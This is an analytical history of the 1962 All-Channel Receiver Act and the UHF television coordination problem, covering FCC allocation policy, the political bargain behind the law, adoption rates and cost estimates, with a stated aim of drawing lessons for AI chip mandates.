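# Television receiver mandates, from the All-Channel Receiver Act to digital tuner rules, and what they imply for AI chips

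## Why UHF television stalled, 1952–1961

A receiver-capability mandate requires every new device of a class to be able to receive a given signal, whether or not its owner ever uses that ability. The main American examples concern television. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 (the 1962 Act) let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that licenses broadcasters, require new sets to receive every channel allocated to television. Forty years later the FCC used the same law to require digital tuners, and broadcasters now want it to do so again for a newer standard, ATSC 3.0. This history bears on AI policy because a rule requiring a governance feature on every AI chip would have much the same form.

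Congress passed the 1962 Act because most of the country's television channels were unused. A television's tuner selects one channel from the broadcasts its antenna picks up and makes that signal usable. A set cannot show a station whose frequency its tuner does not cover, however strong the signal. American stations used two bands, very high frequency (VHF, channels 2 to 13) and ultra-high frequency (UHF, channels 14 to 83), but nearly all sets of the 1950s could tune only VHF.

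In *The Impact of UHF Promotion* (1970), the economist Webbink explains that commercial stations got most of their income from advertising, and that both the rates and the amount of advertising sold depended on audience size. A home without a UHF tuner was worth nothing to a UHF station's advertisers. The key measure is therefore penetration, the share of television homes with at least one set that can receive UHF.

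### The 1952 allocation plan

Every television station needed an FCC licence. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the FCC also chose each station's location, frequency, power and antenna height, and from 1945 it published a table of the channels each city could have. The early table had only VHF channels. Two stations on the same channel had to be several hundred miles apart to avoid interfering with each other, so about 550 stations could fit into the twelve channels nationwide, according to Gilmore (1962) in *Must We Have UHF-TV?*, an article for electronics hobbyists. In September 1948, with interference already a problem, the FCC stopped issuing construction permits while it worked out a new plan. The freeze lasted three and a half years.

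The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order*, released on 14 April 1952, ended the freeze on new television stations. It opened seventy UHF channels and kept the twelve VHF ones. Of its 2,002 station assignments, 1,433 (about 72 per cent) were on UHF. Of those UHF assignments, 1,271 were for commercial stations and the rest for educational ones. The FCC plainly expected television to grow mostly on the new band. It argued that a fixed national table of assignments used the spectrum efficiently, kept channels free for smaller cities that could not yet support a station, and avoided many separate licensing disputes. Its first priority was at least one television service in every part of the country, followed by at least one station in every community, and then a choice of services.

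Those priorities led to intermixture, the assignment of VHF and UHF stations to the same city. A 1962 note in the Harvard Law Review, *The Darkened Channels*, reconstructs the FCC's reasoning. VHF signals travel farther than UHF signals, so the FCC wanted to spread VHF stations as widely as possible to reach rural homes. But their longer range also meant they had to be spaced far apart, which left many cities with room for only one or two. UHF would supply the remaining stations. The FCC assumed that once it allocated the channels, manufacturers would start making all-channel sets and engineers would improve UHF equipment.

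Several companies told the FCC that intermixture, or putting VHF and UHF stations in the same city, would not work. CBS objected to it as early as 1949 and later suggested giving some cities only UHF channels. DuMont, the weakest of the four networks at the time, pointed out that viewers who already had VHF would need an adapter, and often a new antenna, to receive a UHF station. It added that advertisers and networks would prefer stations with an established audience. Television Digest (1952) reported that days before the FCC released its plan, Westinghouse engineer Ralph Harmon presented an analysis implying that the plan would put UHF stations at a competitive disadvantage. Two FCC commissioners, Hennock and Jones, dissented with similar doubts.

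FM radio was a precedent for UHF's difficulties. It had marked technical advantages over AM, but existing radios could not receive it, and it struggled to become established. The FCC argued that AM had been a mature service when FM arrived, whereas VHF television was still young in 1952. But VHF was more established than this argument implied. The 108 VHF stations already on the air kept their channels, and 65 of the 100 largest markets had more than one commercial VHF assignment, so a new UHF station in a big city would usually face at least two VHF rivals whose viewers already owned sets that could receive them.

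### From 121 stations to 75

The plan seemed to work at first. According to Gilmore, 200 of the first 500 applications after the freeze were for UHF stations, partly because several applicants were competing for each remaining VHF channel and a UHF licence was a quicker way onto the air. The numbers of VHF and UHF stations then diverged. The table gives Webbink's counts of commercial stations on the air at the start of selected years.

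| Year | UHF | VHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 6 | 120 |
| 1954 | 121 | 233 |
| 1956 | 97 | 344 |
| 1958 | 84 | 411 |
| 1960 | 75 | 440 |
| 1961 | 76 | 451 |

The net figures understate the number of failures, because new stations replaced some of those that closed. *The Darkened Channels* reports that by January 1960, 55.2 per cent of the UHF stations launched since 1952 had closed, compared with 2.3 per cent of the VHF stations. VHF stations were highly profitable in the same years, so a general shortage of advertising money or of interest in television cannot explain a gap that large.

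### The deadlock, step by step

UHF's trouble began with televisions made before 1952, which could not receive it. Owners who wanted UHF had to pay for new equipment. In 1962 Gilmore priced a converter at $22.95 and a set with a built-in UHF tuner at $20 to $40 more than a similar VHF-only set. A separate outdoor antenna, if needed, cost another $5 to $35. Few people paid, so UHF stations had small audiences and little to offer advertisers.

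Small audiences also made it harder for UHF stations to win affiliations with the networks, which supplied most of the popular programmes to local stations. Networks wanted their programmes on stations that most homes could receive, so they signed with VHF stations where they had a choice. Television Digest (1952) reported that in the spring of 1952, before the new stations had been built, applicants were already complaining that networks would not commit themselves and were holding out for VHF affiliates. CBS and NBC later secured VHF affiliates in most of the large markets that had only two VHF channels. Some UHF stations that did have network programmes lost the best of them to VHF competitors.

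UHF stations without network programmes had to show less popular material, and they lacked the revenue to pay for better programmes or stronger transmitters, so their pictures stayed poor and their range short. Few households therefore found UHF worth the price of a converter. With so few buyers, manufacturers had no reason to build all-channel sets in quantity, and the savings from mass production that the FCC had counted on never came. In 1959–1961 fewer than one in ten of the sets sold could receive UHF, which limited the audience that UHF stations could reach the following year.

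The trade magazine Sponsor (1964) described the same sequence of few sets, few viewers, weak programmes and no sponsors, and reported that nearly 100 UHF stations had gone off the air. Gilmore called it a chicken-and-egg problem. In the federal appeals court ruling *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, Roberts (2003) called it a "logjam of conflicting forces".

### A model with two stable outcomes

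A small calculation shows why such a market can stay stuck even when everyone would be better off if it moved. The numbers are an illustration. Take a city with 200,000 television homes, in which a UHF station earns $3 a year in advertising for each home that can receive it. Running the station costs $300,000 a year, which is Webbink's estimate for a small black-and-white operation. If *p* is penetration, then

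revenue = $3 × 200,000 × *p* = $600,000 × *p*

and the station breaks even when *p* is 0.5, that is, at 50 per cent. At 7 per cent, roughly the national figure in 1962, it takes in $42,000 and loses $258,000. At 55 per cent it takes in $330,000 and makes a profit of $30,000.

Suppose a UHF tuner adds $25 to the price of a set, and a typical household would value a UHF station at $40 over the life of the set if the station stays on the air, and at nothing if it closes. Households replacing their sets will pay for the tuner only if they expect the station to last. If penetration starts at 7 per cent, the station is losing money and looks doomed, so buyers choose VHF-only sets, penetration stays low, and the station closes as everyone expected. If penetration starts at 55 per cent, the station is making money, so buyers choose all-channel sets. Penetration then climbs towards 100 per cent, and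 the station's profit rises towards $300,000 a year.

Both outcomes are stable against small changes. A city that rises from 7 per cent to 12 still has a failing station, and slides back. Which outcome a city reaches depends on whether it starts above or below the break-even point. Every household in the example would be $15 better off at the high outcome, and the station owner would also be better off, but none of them can bring it about alone.

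A station owner could wait for penetration to rise, but the losses would be large. If it rose by five points a year from 7 per cent for as long as the station stayed open, the station would pass break-even after nine years. By then the owner would have lost about $1.24 million, more than four years' running costs. Any competitor could then open a second UHF station and reach the same homes without having borne those losses.

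Manufacturers were in a similar position, with less to gain. A company that put a UHF tuner in all its sets would have to charge more than its rivals for a feature that most buyers could not yet use. Each additional home that could receive UHF would mainly benefit UHF stations and the owners of other UHF sets, who would get better programmes as a result. A *New York Times* editorial of January 1962, quoted in Television Digest (1962), argued that "no single manufacturer is likely to push" sets much more expensive than its rivals' unless some outside force makes them all take the same risk.

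The sacrifice would not have changed the outcome either. If a set lasts ten years, a company with a fifth of the market can raise penetration by about two points a year at best. Zenith and RCA, the two largest manufacturers, together made a little over a third of all American sets, according to Television Digest. If both had put UHF tuners in every set and kept all their customers despite the higher price, penetration in the example would have levelled off at around 38 per cent once every old set had been replaced. That figure is their own third plus 7 per cent of everyone else's sets, and at that level the station would still have been losing money.

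The model is crude because advertising revenue depended on a station's programs and competitors, and households differed in what they would pay. The break-even point would have varied from city to city and may often have been well above 50 per cent.

### Or did people simply not want it?

James Secrest, executive vice-president of the manufacturers' association, wrote to the *Washington Post* in early 1962 that no industry was more competitive than his, and that if the public ever wanted a washing machine attached to a television, some company would build one. On this view, UHF sets were scarce because few people wanted them.

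Unlike a washing machine, a UHF tuner is useful only if enough other households have one to keep a station on the air. Sales would therefore be low whether people disliked UHF or merely doubted that it would survive. Requiring a tuner in every set removes the obstacle if households would value the stations once they existed, but otherwise it makes them pay for something they do not want.

The better evidence comes from cities with established UHF stations. In the Albany–Schenectady–Troy area of New York, which had two UHF stations and one VHF station on the air, 80 per cent of television homes could receive UHF by 1957. In New Orleans the figure was between 60 and 75 per cent, and dealers were selling only all-channel sets. People bought UHF equipment when there was something to watch, and manufacturers supplied it. This is strong evidence that the public had a use for UHF, though it does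 not settle how much people would have paid for a fourth or fifth station in a city already well served by VHF. Even with that many homes able to receive UHF, New Orleans still had only one UHF station, and *The Darkened Channels* lists it among the cities most in need of help.

The lack-of-demand view was surely right in some places. At the example's figures, a station in a city with 80,000 homes would bring in $240,000 a year even if every home were equipped for UHF, and it would still fail. Webbink suspected that many of the 1952 assignments were reserved for towns that would never use them.

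### Weak signals and a bad plan

A rival explanation is that UHF's physical handicaps and the FCC were to blame. UHF signals did have a shorter reach than VHF signals, and they did worse over rough terrain. Gilmore gives the shorter reach as one of two reasons why UHF stations could not compete, although he thought the lack of sets that could receive UHF was more important. The Television Allocations Study Organization, an industry body that tested both bands for the FCC, found that VHF service extended substantially farther from the transmitter.

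It is less clear how much of this was due to physics. FCC Commissioner Robert E. Lee objected that the study had used average transmitter power and tower height, which were low for UHF stations because they had little money. If he was right, the deadlock itself caused part of the signal's weakness. Lee also reported that early results from an experimental station in New York City showed no significant difference between the bands within 25 miles, though others thought VHF had a slight edge and noise in UHF receivers was somewhat more troublesome. In Fresno, California, studies found that UHF coverage equaled VHF coverage, yet the VHF station earned far more in 1958 than its UHF competitors. FM radio had also stalled, despite having a better signal than AM.

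Weak signals and a coordination failure can also occur together. Suppose the UHF signal reached only 70 per cent of the homes in the example that had a capable set. Full penetration would then bring in $420,000, so the good outcome would still be possible, but break-even would rise from 50 per cent penetration to about 71. If the signal reached fewer than half of those homes, the station could not break even at any level of penetration.

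The case against the allocation plan is stronger. UHF stations that faced a single VHF competitor sometimes did well, while those that faced two or more ran heavy losses, and the FCC decided how many they would face. Robert Jones, one of the two dissenting commissioners, later wrote that the plan had been designed to disturb existing licensees as little as possible and had handed them a windfall. Other plans were available, but the choice was harder than the critics suggest. DuMont's first proposal avoided mixing VHF and UHF stations in almost every community, but its revised proposal did not. According to the FCC's comparison, printed in Broadcasting Telecasting (1952), the revised proposal and the FCC's plan both mixed the bands in numerous communities and gave most of those communities identical assignments.

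The FCC's channel plan largely explains why UHF started below break-even, and the coordination problem explains why it stayed there. Since the plan contributed to the problem, the FCC could have changed the plan instead of regulating sets. It could have undone the mixing of VHF and UHF stations city by city, a policy known as deintermixture, or planned for fewer stations. Webbink argued that an unused channel benefits nobody, however neatly a table distributes it, and in 1966 the FCC cut the number of commercial UHF assignments from 1,271 to 590.

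## How Congress came to require UHF tuners, 1961–1964

By 1961 the FCC had spent five years trying to change the plan. In 1956 it said that moving all television to UHF was the best long-run answer, and that meanwhile it would deintermix selected cities one at a time. *The Darkened Channels* counts six cities that the FCC decided to make all-UHF and twelve where it refused, and by mid-1962 only three of the six had changed over. The FCC decided that Fresno should be all-UHF in 1957, all-VHF in 1959 and all-UHF again in 1960. A VHF station also had a right to a hearing before it lost its channel. In Evansville, Indiana, the hearing that followed a 1957 decision lasted until July 1961, and the FCC had still not made a final ruling the next spring.

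Newton Minow, who became FCC chairman in 1961, called television a "vast wasteland". Regulating programmes directly might have breached the First Amendment, so he hoped that more stations would improve television. He told the Senate that he wanted at least four commercial stations in every large population centre, three in middle-sized communities and one in every community of appreciable size, as well as educational television throughout the country. The twelve VHF channels could not accommodate that many stations.

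On 27 July 1961 the FCC proposed removing the single VHF channel from eight markets, including Hartford, Connecticut, and Madison, Wisconsin, a step known as deintermixture. It also proposed adding VHF stations in eight other markets at less than the normal spacing, which would cause some interference, and decided to ask Congress for the power to require all-channel sets. The commissioners split four to three on deintermixture but were unanimous about the request to Congress.

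### Who would have paid

The main options put the cost of rescuing UHF on different people.

| Option | Who would have paid |
|---|---|
| Make selected cities all-UHF | VHF stations and viewers in those cities |
| Move all television to UHF | Every VHF station, and every household without a UHF tuner |
| Remove the excise tax on all-channel sets | The US Treasury |
| Subsidise UHF stations directly | Taxpayers |
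| Require UHF tuners in new sets | Everyone who bought a new set, with or without a UHF station nearby |

Deintermixture was expensive for the few stations it affected. In Bakersfield, California, an FCC hearing examiner found that the VHF station would have to spend $428,085 to convert to UHF at high power, and at least $300,000 even if it bought used equipment and sold some of its own. Local viewers would have needed converters and often new antennas, and some feared losing a station altogether. UHF would have spread quickly in the city, because households would have needed UHF equipment to watch television at all. But the policy could apply to only a minority of markets. *The Darkened Channels* cites a University of Wisconsin study which found that more than 80 per cent of markets were already all-VHF, including many one- and two-station markets where viewers most needed more choice.

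Commissioner Robert E. Lee wanted to move every station to UHF. At $300,000 each, converting the 458 commercial VHF stations on the air at the start of 1962 would have cost about $137 million. Webbink reports that Congress never took the plan very seriously because of the capital cost. *The Darkened Channels* points out that the plan had one real advantage. If the FCC had set a date far enough ahead for old sets to wear out, people would have bought all-channel sets without a law on receivers.

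Tax relief was the mildest proposal. In 1955, NBC had asked for the repeal of the federal excise tax on all-channel sets so that they would cost no more than VHF-only sets. The FCC suggested in 1956 that Congress look into it. If the saving had covered the full cost of the tuner, buyers would have had little reason to choose a VHF-only set. A smaller saving would have reduced the manufacturers' problem but not solved it.

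Webbink thought it "quite likely" that direct subsidies to UHF stations would have been far more effective than the receiver law, at a lower real cost to society. This is plausible, because households in Albany had bought UHF equipment when there were stations worth watching, and a subsidy could have kept such stations on the air until enough households did so. Congress was not opposed to subsidies on principle, since in the spring of 1962 it approved $32 million in matching grants for educational stations. But unlike a subsidy, the receiver law kept its cost out of the federal budget, because buyers paid for the tuner in the price of the set. At $25 a tuner, the buyers of about 1.3 million sets would together have paid as much as the whole grant programme.

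Commissioner Frederick Ford put the extra cost at $15 to $25, and the manufacturers' association put it at $30. The requirement was one of the slowest remedies proposed because it would do nothing for sets already in people's homes. But it had a political advantage, since the cost to each person was small and the millions who would pay it did not yet know they would.

### The bargain

The FCC's earlier attempts at deintermixture had mostly involved unused VHF channels. In 1961 it proposed to take channels from stations already on the air. Their owners, viewers and congressmen objected loudly, and the FCC received some 3,000 filings on its proposals. When the House Commerce Committee opened hearings in March 1962, it was considering the receiver bill and nine measures to stop the FCC from replacing VHF channels with UHF ones. The trade magazine Broadcasting, in *Is the FCC ready to take half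 a loaf?* (1962), reported that about 20 congressmen asked the committee to save VHF in their districts. Robert Hemphill of South Carolina told Minow that the FCC had done "my people a great disservice" by even proposing to delete a channel in Columbia.

Senator John Pastore, who had introduced the Senate version of the receiver bill, had already advised Minow to look for a compromise, and Minow later said he "got the message". At the House hearing, the committee's chairman, Oren Harris, suggested one when he asked whether the FCC would put off deintermixture for "five, six, or seven years" to see what all-channel sets did for UHF. Minow called the idea "very fruitful, very promising", but he opposed writing a ban on deintermixture into the law because the FCC needed flexibility. He also admitted that the FCC had never thought the receiver bill had "much of a chance".

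CBS president Frank Stanton supported the receiver bill but would have preferred that it also ban deintermixture. He settled for Harris's moratorium, saying that "a compromise is better than nothing". He conceded that the receiver law mattered more to him than a statutory freeze, though he still wanted some protection for VHF stations.

ABC, the weakest network, supported deintermixture. Its vice-president Robert Coe said that the eight changes would give four million viewers all three networks for the first time, according to Broadcasting's *House group hears deintermixture pros, cons* (1962). Several UHF owners agreed, including those in Decatur, Illinois, and Erie, Pennsylvania, who stood to gain directly. Lester Lindow, who spoke for a group of mainly VHF stations, replied that selective deintermixture was "geographically impossible" and would end in all-UHF television. Both sides supported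 the receiver bill, which nearly all of the more than 20 witnesses endorsed.

The set makers were divided. Their trade body, the Electronic Industries Association, opposed the bill, and James Secrest promised on its behalf to "fight it to the bitter end", though he did not expect to win. But General Electric supported the bill, as did RCA, which also owned NBC. RCA asked Congress to limit the FCC's new authority to VHF and UHF tuners, so that the agency could not regulate the rest of the set, and to remove the excise tax from all-channel models.

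On 16 March the FCC wrote to Harris and promised that, if Congress passed the bill that session, it would not go ahead with the eight cases, would allow time to see whether all-channel sets achieved the FCC's aims, and would tell the committee before trying deintermixture again. The promise had no fixed end date and did not cover four older cases, in Evansville, Bakersfield, and Springfield and Peoria, Illinois.

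The House passed the bill on 2 May by 279 votes to 90. Opponents said the public would pay for a feature many people might never need, and that Congress was setting a bad precedent by telling manufacturers what to put in a product that posed no danger. Television Digest (1962) also recorded the defeat of an amendment by J. Arthur Younger of California that would have made VHF stations broadcast on UHF as well. The amendment would have given viewers a reason to buy UHF equipment, but at the stations' expense. NAEB, the educational broadcasters' association, reported that the Senate committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 2. The full Senate passed it by voice vote in June, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 July.

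Television Digest thought the bargain was decisive, because Congress was ready to pass the law as soon as the FCC dropped the plans that threatened powerful constituents. Commissioner Lee later said much the same. The history supports this view, since people had been proposing such a law since 1954 without result. Educational broadcasters, with about two-thirds of their reserved channels on UHF, also badly wanted the bill, and Kennedy endorsed it two days before the FCC sent its letter. But neither could offer to leave the local station of a congressman from Hartford or Columbia alone, as the FCC did. VHF owners continued to back UHF after the law had passed. In 1964 Lindow told Sponsor that their motive was "enlightened self-interest", since the alternative was to add more VHF stations and accept the interference. If UHF failed, the FCC could also revive the idea of moving all stations there.

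### What the Act says

The All-Channel Receiver Act, *Public Law 87-529* (1962), is less than a page long. It added two provisions to the Communications Act of 1934, now sections 303(s) and 330 of Title 47 of the US Code.

Section 303(s) gives the FCC "authority to require" that television sets be able to receive UHF channels, but Congress did not itself order manufacturers to build UHF tuners. The agency could choose the date and the technical details, or make no rule at all, in which case VHF-only sets would have remained legal.

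The FCC's authority covers apparatus "designed to receive television pictures broadcast simultaneously with sound". On a plain reading, that excludes a monitor built only to show pictures from a closed-circuit camera. The FCC may require covered sets to be capable of "adequately receiving all frequencies allocated by the Commission to television broadcasting". The text does not mention UHF. The wording limits the FCC to regulating reception, which is close to what RCA had asked for, but "adequately" gave the agency some authority over how well a set must work. Courts later had to decide how much authority that word gave, and whether "all frequencies" could support a rule about digital signals.

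Section 330 prohibits anyone from shipping a set in interstate commerce, or importing one, "for sale or resale to the public" unless it complies with the FCC's rules. Carriers that only transport sets are exempt. The duty therefore falls on manufacturers, importers and dealers who send sets across state lines. Households could keep using VHF-only sets.

The wording does not cover sets made and sold within a single state. Walter Rogers of Texas, who supported the bill, pointed to this gap in the House debate to reassure H. R. Gross of Iowa that the bill would not take away the public's freedom to choose. Rogers said a Texan could still buy a VHF-only set in Chicago and take it home. Gross asked whether the buyer would have to drive there from Amarillo. Rogers replied that the buyer could telephone the shop and have the set shipped, and the two men argued over whether that shipment would break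 the law.

The gap probably mattered little to a national manufacturer, which would have had to make a separate model for buyers in its home state to use it. Congress nevertheless drafted later receiver rules more tightly. In *Title 47* of the U.S. Code, the subsections on closed captions and on technology for blocking programmes cover manufacture as well as interstate shipment, while the subsection on tuners still does not cover manufacture.

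### Why binding everyone removed the penalty

The requirement imposed the same extra cost on every manufacturer, removing the price disadvantage that had kept any one company from adding the tuner before its competitors did. Buyers could put off replacing a set because prices had risen, but they could not avoid the increase by switching brands. A voluntary agreement would have been weaker, since any company that stayed outside it could have undercut the rest.

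Without the import clause, foreign manufacturers could have kept selling VHF-only sets at the old price. Companies could still compete under the rule on the cost and quality of their tuners, and each now had a reason to find the cheapest one that complied.

### From signature to cut-off

The FCC let the industry help set the timetable. *All-Channel Receiver Developments*, a report for educational broadcasters from the summer of 1962, says that the agency promised a reasonable transition and asked the manufacturers' association to suggest a starting date and acceptable noise and sensitivity figures for UHF tuners.

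Manufacturers wanted the UHF tuner requirement to start in July 1964. At a meeting with FCC staff in late August, they said that starting a year earlier would require a crash programme costing up to $4.5 million per company. Television Digest (1962) quoted an FCC spokesman who could not imagine the agency imposing such a burden and thought the industry needed the extra year for research on push-button tuning, antennas and oscillators. The $4.5 million figure is weak evidence of the cost of an earlier start, because it was the top of a range supplied by the companies that would have had to pay it.

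The association also asked the FCC to apply the ban by date of manufacture, and suggested covering sets made after March or April 1964. A ban on shipping any VHF-only set after a given day might have left a distributor with a warehouse full of sets that it could not send to another state. The association said its proposal would not alter manufacturers' plans and would greatly help dealers.

The FCC proposed its rule in September 1962 and adopted it in November. The rule required sets made after 30 April 1964 to receive UHF as well as VHF. Manufacturers had about 17 months to comply from the rule's adoption, and nearly 22 from the day Kennedy signed the law. Dealers could still sell VHF-only sets made before the deadline.

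In May 1962 Secrest predicted a bad year or two in which the public would "wait & see" what the new sets were like, dealers would cut their orders for VHF-only models, and manufacturers would struggle to decide when to switch. He was campaigning against the bill at the time, and the FCC had not yet agreed to the long lead time and the manufacturing-date rule, which removed much of the risk of unsaleable stock. By late August manufacturers were telling the FCC that they had already increased production of all-channel sets, which might make up 20 to 25 per cent of output in 1963, compared with 5.5 per cent in 1961.

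Late in 1963 the FCC felt it necessary to tell the industry that it was serious about the all-channel law and would not abandon UHF, according to Television Digest (1963). Sponsor reported in 1964 that the UHF tuner requirement had caused many problems for manufacturers and distributors. Sponsor also listed the Electronic Industries Association, which had fought the bill, among the organisations now championing UHF.

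Broadcasters moved more slowly. When Sponsor's article appeared in 1964, only one new UHF station had opened that year, and companies with construction permits were not hurrying to build. They had reason to wait, because fewer than one home in ten could receive UHF that year. In the earlier example of a city with 200,000 television homes, a rule covering every new set would raise UHF penetration by about nine percentage points a year if sets lasted ten years. A UHF station that opened at 7 per cent penetration would reach break-even after about five years instead of nine, but its owner would still lose about $730,000 before then.

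## What the UHF requirement achieved and cost

From May 1964 every new television had a UHF tuner, but the stock of sets in use changed only as households replaced old ones. Webbink gives UHF penetration as 9.6 per cent in 1964 and 54.9 per cent in 1969. *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation* (Krasnow, 1982) puts it at 95 per cent by about 1980.

### How fast capable sets spread

A simple formula describes this kind of spread. Suppose that each year a fixed fraction *r* of the homes still without a capable set acquire one. If penetration starts at *s*₀, then after *t* years

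penetration = 1 − (1 − *s*₀)(1 − *r*)^*t*

In 1964, 90.4 per cent of television homes could not receive UHF. Five years later that share had halved to 45.1 per cent, which implies that *r* was about 13 per cent. If that share kept halving every five years, 90 per cent of television homes would be able to receive UHF about 16 years after 1964, and 95 per cent after nearly 21 years.

| Year | Actual penetration (%) | Formula with *r* = 13% |
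|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 1965 | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| 1966 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| 1967 | 42.1 | 40.5 |
| 1969 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| 1980 | 95 | 90.3 |

The actual pace was uneven. Between 1964 and 1965 only 7 per cent of the homes without a capable set acquired one, partly because shops could still sell VHF-only sets made before the deadline. Between 1966 and 1967 the rate was 20 per cent. If Krasnow's figure is right, the rate averaged about 18 per cent a year after 1969, and 95 per cent of homes had a capable set four or five years earlier than the formula predicted. Colour television probably helped. Nielsen (1980) reported that 83 per cent of households owned a colour set by September 1979. Few of those sets can have been older than the UHF rule, so most families that bought one for its colour picture also got a UHF tuner.

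Many of the new sets went to homes that could already receive UHF. Webbink counts 55 million sets sold from 1964 to 1968, more than the 52.7 million homes that had television in 1965 according to TVB's *National Television Penetration Trends* (2022). But only about 27 million more homes could receive UHF by 1969, so manufacturers sold roughly two sets with UHF tuners for every home that gained UHF reception.

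Some homes could receive UHF through a converter or a cable system, without a tuner required by the rule. The 1970 census counted their sets as UHF-equipped too, according to the form reproduced in IPUMS's *Questionnaire Text*. Even with this broad definition, only 158 of 1,520 television households in Summit County, Utah, reported a UHF-equipped set, according to a local newspaper's *Census Report Gives Details on All Utilities*. New sets sold in Utah had the same tuners as those sold elsewhere, so slow replacement of old sets can hardly explain the whole gap with the national figure. Some people may not have known that they owned a UHF tuner.

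### More stations, but few profits

Broadcasters waited for an audience that could receive UHF before adding stations. There were 88 commercial UHF stations in January 1964 and still 88 a year later. The number then more than doubled, to 182 by January 1970. Educational UHF stations rose from 32 in January 1964 to 105 in January 1970.

Webbink nevertheless concluded that the law was a mistake and that Congress should repeal it. He thought it had helped station owners a little and viewers even less. UHF stations as a group made small profits in three of the seven years from 1962 to 1968 and lost money in the other four. The share reporting a profit fell from 57.3 per cent in 1962 to 44.9 per cent in 1968, while the number earning more than $100,000 a year before tax rose from 19 to 21.

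These figures make the law look worse than it was. Webbink himself says a new station could not expect a profit for one to three years, and at least 69 of the 168 commercial UHF stations on the air in January 1969 were less than three years old. National penetration had only just passed 50 per cent, the break-even point in the earlier example.

Profit per station is a poor measure of the requirement's benefit. If more sets that can receive UHF make a city more attractive to UHF broadcasters, new owners will apply for licences and divide the audience until a typical station earns little more than before. Most of the benefit then appears as extra stations.

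Webbink's evidence on programmes is stronger. The country gained 131 commercial stations, VHF and UHF combined, between 1960 and 1968, but it had 285 television markets, so the average market gained less than half a station. He cites a study of 59 markets that sorted programmes into twenty types. In any half-hour between 6 and 11 p.m., viewers could choose from one type in a market with one station, an average of 3.6 in a market with five, and about six in a market with ten. One extra educational station added more types than two extra commercial ones. Another survey found that local programming stayed at about sixteen hours a week per station from 1962 to 1967.

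The twenty types were so broad that westerns, war stories, spy series and detective series all counted as "dramatic adventure". A viewer who disliked westerns could therefore gain from a new station without the measure changing. But Minow was not asking for a second detective series when he called for more stations. The new stations also did not quickly produce a fourth network. One attempt, the United Network, failed within months in 1967, and Webbink quotes a forecast that there would be too few stations and too little advertising to support one even in 1980.

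### The price of a new station

Webbink estimated that buyers had paid at least $550 million for UHF tuners, at $10 for each of the 55 million sets. He calculated that this was about $6 million for each of the 91 new UHF stations. A small black-and-white station cost about $300,000 to build and about the same each year to run. On his figures, the $550 million would have funded grants of $300,000 a year for five years to more than 360 stations.

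Webbink's calculation overstates the cost per station in two ways. He assumed that about a tenth of buyers would have chosen a UHF tuner without the law, yet he attributed the cost of all 55 million tuners to it. Excluding those buyers reduces the total cost to $495 million. He also counted stations only up to January 1968, although his sales figures run to the end of that year. By January 1969 the number of stations had risen by 145, 80 of them commercial and 65 educational. With both corrections, the cost per station falls to $3.4 million.

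The price of the tuner is less certain. Webbink's $10 figure was already lower than the forecasts made before the law. In 1965 the FCC claimed the law had not raised set prices at all, which Webbink attributes to a misunderstanding of the price index. In an interview the same year, cited by Krasnow, an official of the manufacturers' association said prices had risen by $5 to $7 or not at all. The association had fought the law partly over cost and had little reason to understate the increase, so the low figure deserves some weight. The table applies three possible prices to the corrected numbers of sets and stations.

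| Extra price per set | Total, 1964–1968 | Cost per added UHF station |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $248 million | $1.7 million |
| $10 | $495 million | $3.4 million |
| $25 | $1.24 billion | $8.5 million |

The law's effects took decades, but extending the count past 1970 does not necessarily lower the cost per added station, because people kept buying televisions. Krasnow counts 406 UHF stations in late 1981, 286 more than in January 1964. If Americans had bought 12 million sets a year after 1968 and the tuner had always cost $10, the total cost would have reached about $1.9 billion, or $6.6 million per added station.

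That calculation assumes that nine buyers in ten would still have refused a UHF tuner in 1981. By then only 16 per cent of the commercial UHF channels in the 100 largest markets were vacant and without an applicant, so many more people would have wanted a UHF tuner. As UHF became worth watching, the law forced fewer people to buy a tuner they didn't want.

Webbink did not estimate what the new stations were worth to viewers. If each station could reach 100,000 homes, $3.4 million per station would come to a one-time cost of $34 a home for years of an additional channel. Some households would have considered that a good price. Households in places without a UHF station paid for the same tuner and got nothing from it.

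### Spectrum and cable

Webbink thought the tuners cost less than keeping television's frequencies from other users, such as operators of two-way radios in vehicles. He valued the spectrum used by commercial television at $290 million or more a year in 1966, by treating profits above a 20 per cent return on tangible property as rent from the spectrum. But most of those profits belonged to VHF stations. UHF stations were barely profitable, so the same method would value their channels at close to zero.

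Webbink had no firm figure for how much other users would have paid for the UHF frequencies, which is the amount that matters here. The FCC had already reserved the band for television in 1952, ten years before the receiver law, so the law only made the band harder to take back. FCC Commissioner Quello later urged caution about giving more of it to mobile radio because UHF television might be on the verge of a boom.

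The greater harm may have been to cable television. Cable systems used tall antennas to pick up stations as far as 200 miles away and delivered as many as forty programmes to homes by wire. From 1966 the FCC required a hearing before a cable system could bring distant stations into any of the 100 largest markets, and one of the tests was the health of UHF. The FCC cited the receiver law as a sign of how much Congress and the public had staked on UHF. Webbink objected that the FCC was protecting stations from a service that offered viewers more choice.

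Once the public had paid for half a billion dollars' worth of tuners, it became harder for the FCC to let cable make them useless. But the tuner law did not oblige the FCC to restrict cable, and VHF station owners would have wanted protection without it. Cable was not obviously cheap either. Webbink cites one estimate of $60 a household to wire a city and another of $170 or more, though advocates expected large savings on antennas and transmitters.

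### Would UHF have grown anyway?

Webbink suspected that much of the growth in UHF came from a shortage of VHF channels. By January 1970, stations were using 508 of the 551 commercial VHF assignments, so a new station in most cities had to use a UHF channel.

The station counts allow a rough estimate of how much of UHF's growth came from a shortage of VHF channels. VHF gained 65 commercial stations between 1958 and 1964, but only 32 between 1964 and 1970. If UHF gained all 33 of the stations that VHF would have added at its earlier pace, they account for about a third of the 94 that UHF gained in the later period. A shortage of VHF channels can push applicants from one band to the other, but it cannot explain why the total number of new commercial stations rose from 69 in the first six years to 126 in the next six. Advertising may also have grown faster in the later period, so we can't credit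 the law with all of the remaining two-thirds. The timing does fit the law, since UHF stations began to multiply only after penetration had started to rise.

The law's effect on educational stations is harder to identify, because they had been multiplying on UHF since 1959 and federal grants supplied about 60 per cent of the money spent on building educational television between 1962 and 1966. Sets that could receive UHF gave those stations a potential audience but did not fund their programmes.

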